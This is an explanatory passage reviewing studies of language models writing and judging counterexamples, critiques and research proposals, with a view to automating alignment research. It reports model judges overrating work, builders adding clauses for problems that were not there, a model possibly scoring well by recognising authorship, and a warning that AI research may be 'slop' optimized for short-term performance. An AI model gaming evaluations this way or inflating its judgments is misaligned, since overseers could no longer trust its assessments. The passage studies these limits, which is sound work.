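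*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) reports the experiment most like a builder–breaker game. One copy of a model tried to break a definition of a concept such as "friend" or "game", another copy repaired it, and the process repeated. A good counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. A bad counterexample, to the claim that neighbors live close together, was a rural family whose nearest neighbors may be two miles away. The judges said that two miles can count as close in the countryside.

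Five people trained in philosophy or linguistics judged 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus judged them too. On average, the people accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. The people often disagreed with one another, so there was no perfect standard to measure Opus against. But in 96 of the 108 cases where a person and Opus disagreed, Opus was the one that accepted the counterexample.

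The share of counterexamples that were valid by Opus's generous standard fell from 69% in the first round to 17–30% in the last five of ten rounds. In longer games between different models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but its accuracy, again as judged by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The builder may have been adding clauses to fix problems that didn't exist.

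Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made almost no difference. With this history, 35% of Opus's counterexamples were valid, compared with 36% without it. Some conditions also kept disappearing and returning. In the definition of "expert", the requirement to understand principles came and went about four times per game. The CEGIS loop that kept only its latest counterexample had much the same problem. A formal loop can test each new program on the stored cases, but testing a prose definition on them requires a reliable judge.

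Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested the judging separately in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of written positions on topics that included AI safety and decision theory, and experts rated how well each critique worked. One position claimed to derive a moral duty from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. One critique objected that the first statement already contains an "ought", but that statement only reports what she believes, and the moral claim enters with the second. The experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, whereas Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

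GPT-5 was the best of the models at ranking critiques of the same position, with a weighted error rate of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn such reasoning mainly from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. They also warn that a model could score well by recognizing who wrote a critique, since most of the model-written ones were weak.

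Models can also overrate proposals. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to judge 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, reconstructed from conference papers and labeled with the reviewers' soundness scores, and found a "pervasive optimism bias". In a builder–breaker game, a judge that overrates proposals lets flawed strategies through, while one that overrates counterexamples throws out good strategies. These errors won't reliably cancel out, so anyone using a model as a judge should measure both.

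Newer models may do better, but improvement is hard to measure on questions without an answer key. In its work on automated alignment researchers, Anthropic gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Christiano wants to automate as much of ARC's work as possible, but in *Returning to ARC* he warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" optimized for short-term performance.

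For now, it makes sense to let models suggest failure stories and have people decide which are valid. If a researcher accepted counterexamples at the same rate as Drucker and Mahowald's human judges, they would have to read about three to find a valid one, and probably more in later rounds.
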